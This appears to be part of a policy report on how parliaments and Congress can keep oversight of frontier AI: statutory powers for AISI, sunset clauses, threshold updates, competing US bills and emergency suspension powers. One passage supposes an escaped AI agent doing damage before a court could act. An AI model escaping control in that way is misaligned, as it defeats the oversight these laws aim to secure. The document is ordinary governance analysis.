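A law could guarantee three things that would otherwise depend on goodwill. AISI could have a right to see models, including those that companies use only internally. It could have a duty to report directly to Parliament, so that MPs wouldn't depend on a prime minister choosing to read out a letter. Parliament could also have a say in who runs AISI, as it does with the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the British government's economic forecasts. The chancellor can't appoint the head of that office without the consent of a Commons committee.

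A law compelling companies to cooperate with AISI may make their lawyers more cautious, since companies now share information partly because AISI isn't a regulator. A statute that lists today's tests would also become outdated. These are reasons to write the law in general terms, with a clear right of access and few technical details. A law is still worth having, because some companies have already declined to submit models voluntarily.

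On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator to deal with severe risks to human rights. Two months later, the business committee asked for a narrower bill on AI safety and security. With a single regulator, someone wrongly refused a benefit would have one place to complain, instead of having to work out which regulator is responsible. But a bill that covers welfare, policing, copyright and frontier models would attract amendments from everyone with an interest in any of them. Parliament would do better to pass the narrow bill first. Ministers might then treat AI legislation as finished, so the human rights committee should ask for a date for the wider bill before it agrees to wait.

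### Keeping a law up to date

Review and expiry clauses are the usual remedy for a law that may become outdated. A review clause requires the government to report on how the law is working, but the law continues whatever the findings. An expiry clause, often called a sunset clause, ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

Expiry clauses force a decision, but they favour whoever wants the law to end. Congress let its security rules for high-risk chemical plants expire in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator objected to a quick vote and the deadline passed. AI companies that disliked a safety law could try to end it the same way, and would only need to delay its renewal. Expiry clauses are far better suited to powers that a government might abuse, such as an emergency power to stop a model, than to duties on companies.

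An expiry date also makes sense for limits on other legislatures. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the override.

Legislators can also delegate, letting a minister or regulator fill in or update the details. Ritchie and colleagues recommend this for Britain, with a regulator that applies broad principles to the most advanced developers. Delegation is quick, but it moves decisions away from elected members, so it matters how much control they keep.

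The definition of a frontier model is a good test of whether oversight can keep up, because it often depends on how much computing a company used in training. As methods improve, companies can build equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss dangerous ones. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold. The European Parliament then has three months to block the change by an absolute majority of its members, and it can extend that period by another three months. In Britain, ministers could change a threshold by regulation, and both Houses would have to approve important changes. But they can't amend regulations, and the Commons hasn't rejected any since 1979.

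Two American bills take opposite approaches to updates. A 2025 bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That is nearly as hard as passing a new law, since the president can veto a joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary act alone, but only to raise the thresholds. If a company found a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, the under secretary couldn't lower the thresholds to cover it until Congress changed the law. The European arrangement seems best, because an update takes effect unless members block it.

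In post-legislative scrutiny, a parliament checks, some time after a law takes effect, whether the government carried it out and whether it worked. Since 2008, British departments have been expected to send the relevant committee a memorandum on each new Act three to five years after it passes. That is far too long to wait for a law on frontier AI, though it may be reasonable for one on gambling. A first review after one year would help. Parliament could also have a review begin automatically when AISI reported that a model had passed a particular test, or when a serious incident occurred.

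After the European Parliament passed the AI Act, its internal market and civil liberties committees set up a joint group to follow how the Commission and national governments carried it out, without waiting for a formal review. Implementation soon fell behind schedule, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for uses such as sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

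Parliament had to approve the delay, so the members monitoring the Act belonged to the institution that agreed to weaken its timetable. Agreeing may have been sensible, because a company can't follow a standard nobody has written. But monitoring could only reveal the delay, and the experts were still missing. The group would be more useful now if it published a list of the unfinished standards, with the body responsible for each, well before December 2027. Otherwise members may face another request for more time.

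### The bills in Congress

Congress has plenty of proposals. Obernolte and Trahan split their 269-page draft into 11 bills to avoid sending a single bill through as many as eight committees. The bills that went to the House Science Committee cleared it in the summer of 2026, but by mid-September none had reached the floor. Saxena quotes Obernolte calling it "a frustratingly slow process". Sponsors will have to start again with any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

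Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. (Senator Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, according to Crowell & Moring.) Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan want the government to monitor how companies use AI to build better AI, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler want the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, to review models before release.

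| Bill | Who tests | Who can block a model | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Companies, with private auditors and verifiers | Commerce secretary | Between six months and two years after the law passes |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Companies, with an outside check | The government, in an emergency | Not announced |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | A government centre, if the company agrees | Nobody | No duties on companies |
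| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA, unless it misses its deadline | Once the Commerce Department has written the rules |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these. A large developer would have to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and an outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed it. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed private verifier to judge whether the plan was good enough.

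The bill's standard for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Whether they do is largely a judgement about values, and the verifier's unelected staff would make it. Congress could give them more guidance by setting a maximum acceptable risk in the law, or by asking a citizens' assembly to recommend one.

The duties would also start late. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a company could wait a year after the first licence before hiring a verifier. The first assessment might take another six months, so it could arrive about two years after the law passed even if everyone met the deadlines. Incident reporting could begin sooner, after six months. Congress could shorten the wait by giving the new under secretary temporary authority to test models until the verifiers were ready.

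If a verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and that any renewal would require a new finding. Congress would receive every order, and a report every six months on how the orders were used. The company could challenge an order in court, but the order would apply in the meantime.

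Anthropic would prefer a judge to decide first. Its draft bill would make the Commerce Department ask a federal court to stop a model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also discussing a role for the courts in September. Anthropic has reason to worry about officials who can act alone. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But an escaped AI agent could do a lot of damage before a hearing, so the FRONTIER Act's approach seems better for emergencies. It would also give companies some protection, because it would be the government's only way to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophe.

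Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and the company would then generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This unusual answer to slow government prevents officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. But a staff shortage at the NSA could let a dangerous model through, so Congress would have to fund the reviewers properly.

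The SAFE AI proposal differs from the original FRONTIER Act mainly on state law. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could pass stricter laws. The outline proposes civil penalties and emergency powers, but doesn't specify who would do the outside checks or what Congress would be told about incidents.

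States have moved faster than Congress. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, that New York's follows in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The original FRONTIER Act would override state rules on these subjects. If it did so on passage, companies could go up to a year without a legal duty to publish a safety plan, because the federal duty would not yet have begun. Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework anyone had proposed in *Congress Should Do Something*, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

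Trahan may now agree with part of this criticism. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't accepted the changes. She may go ahead without him, but a president who dislikes AI regulation will find it easier to veto a bill that has lost its main Republican sponsor.

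### An accord without a vote

President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia took a much faster route when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to AP, they agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety and did not rule out later regulation. Seventeen days earlier, Dario Amodei had published his call for the industry to slow down.

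The accord was reached quickly because no legislature voted on it. For the same reason, nobody can enforce it in court, and a company can stop using the auditors if it finds them inconvenient. Members of Congress also had no formal chance to ask what the auditors should look for or whether the public would see their findings. A voluntary agreement is better than nothing while Congress debates legislation, as long as members don't accept it as a substitute for a law.

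Parliaments could also make use of the accord. Six companies have now accepted outside auditors in principle, so they will struggle to argue that a bill requiring outside audits is unworkable. A committee could ask each company who its auditor is, what the auditor has seen and who pays for the audit. If a company has no answer after six months, that would be good evidence that the accord's terms should be compulsory.

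### Slowing AI down instead

Parliaments can also keep up if the technology moves more slowly. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the campaign group Irreplaceable, told AP that a halt to frontier development would give Congress time to write good laws. Amodei opposes a pause, but on 30 November he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar thought this was inadequate and repeated his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

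A wait of two or three months could matter more than it sounds. If a company produces a new generation of models every six months, the wait would stretch this to eight or nine months and slow progress by a quarter to a third. Task lengths would then double about every five and a half to six months instead of every four. In the 18 months a law might take, they would grow about eight- to tenfold instead of 23-fold.

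That assumes that progress depends entirely on new generations and that companies in other countries wait too, and neither is certain. Congress would also first have to pass a law requiring the waiting period, and that might itself take 18 months. Companies could voluntarily start waiting sooner, and Amodei said Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.
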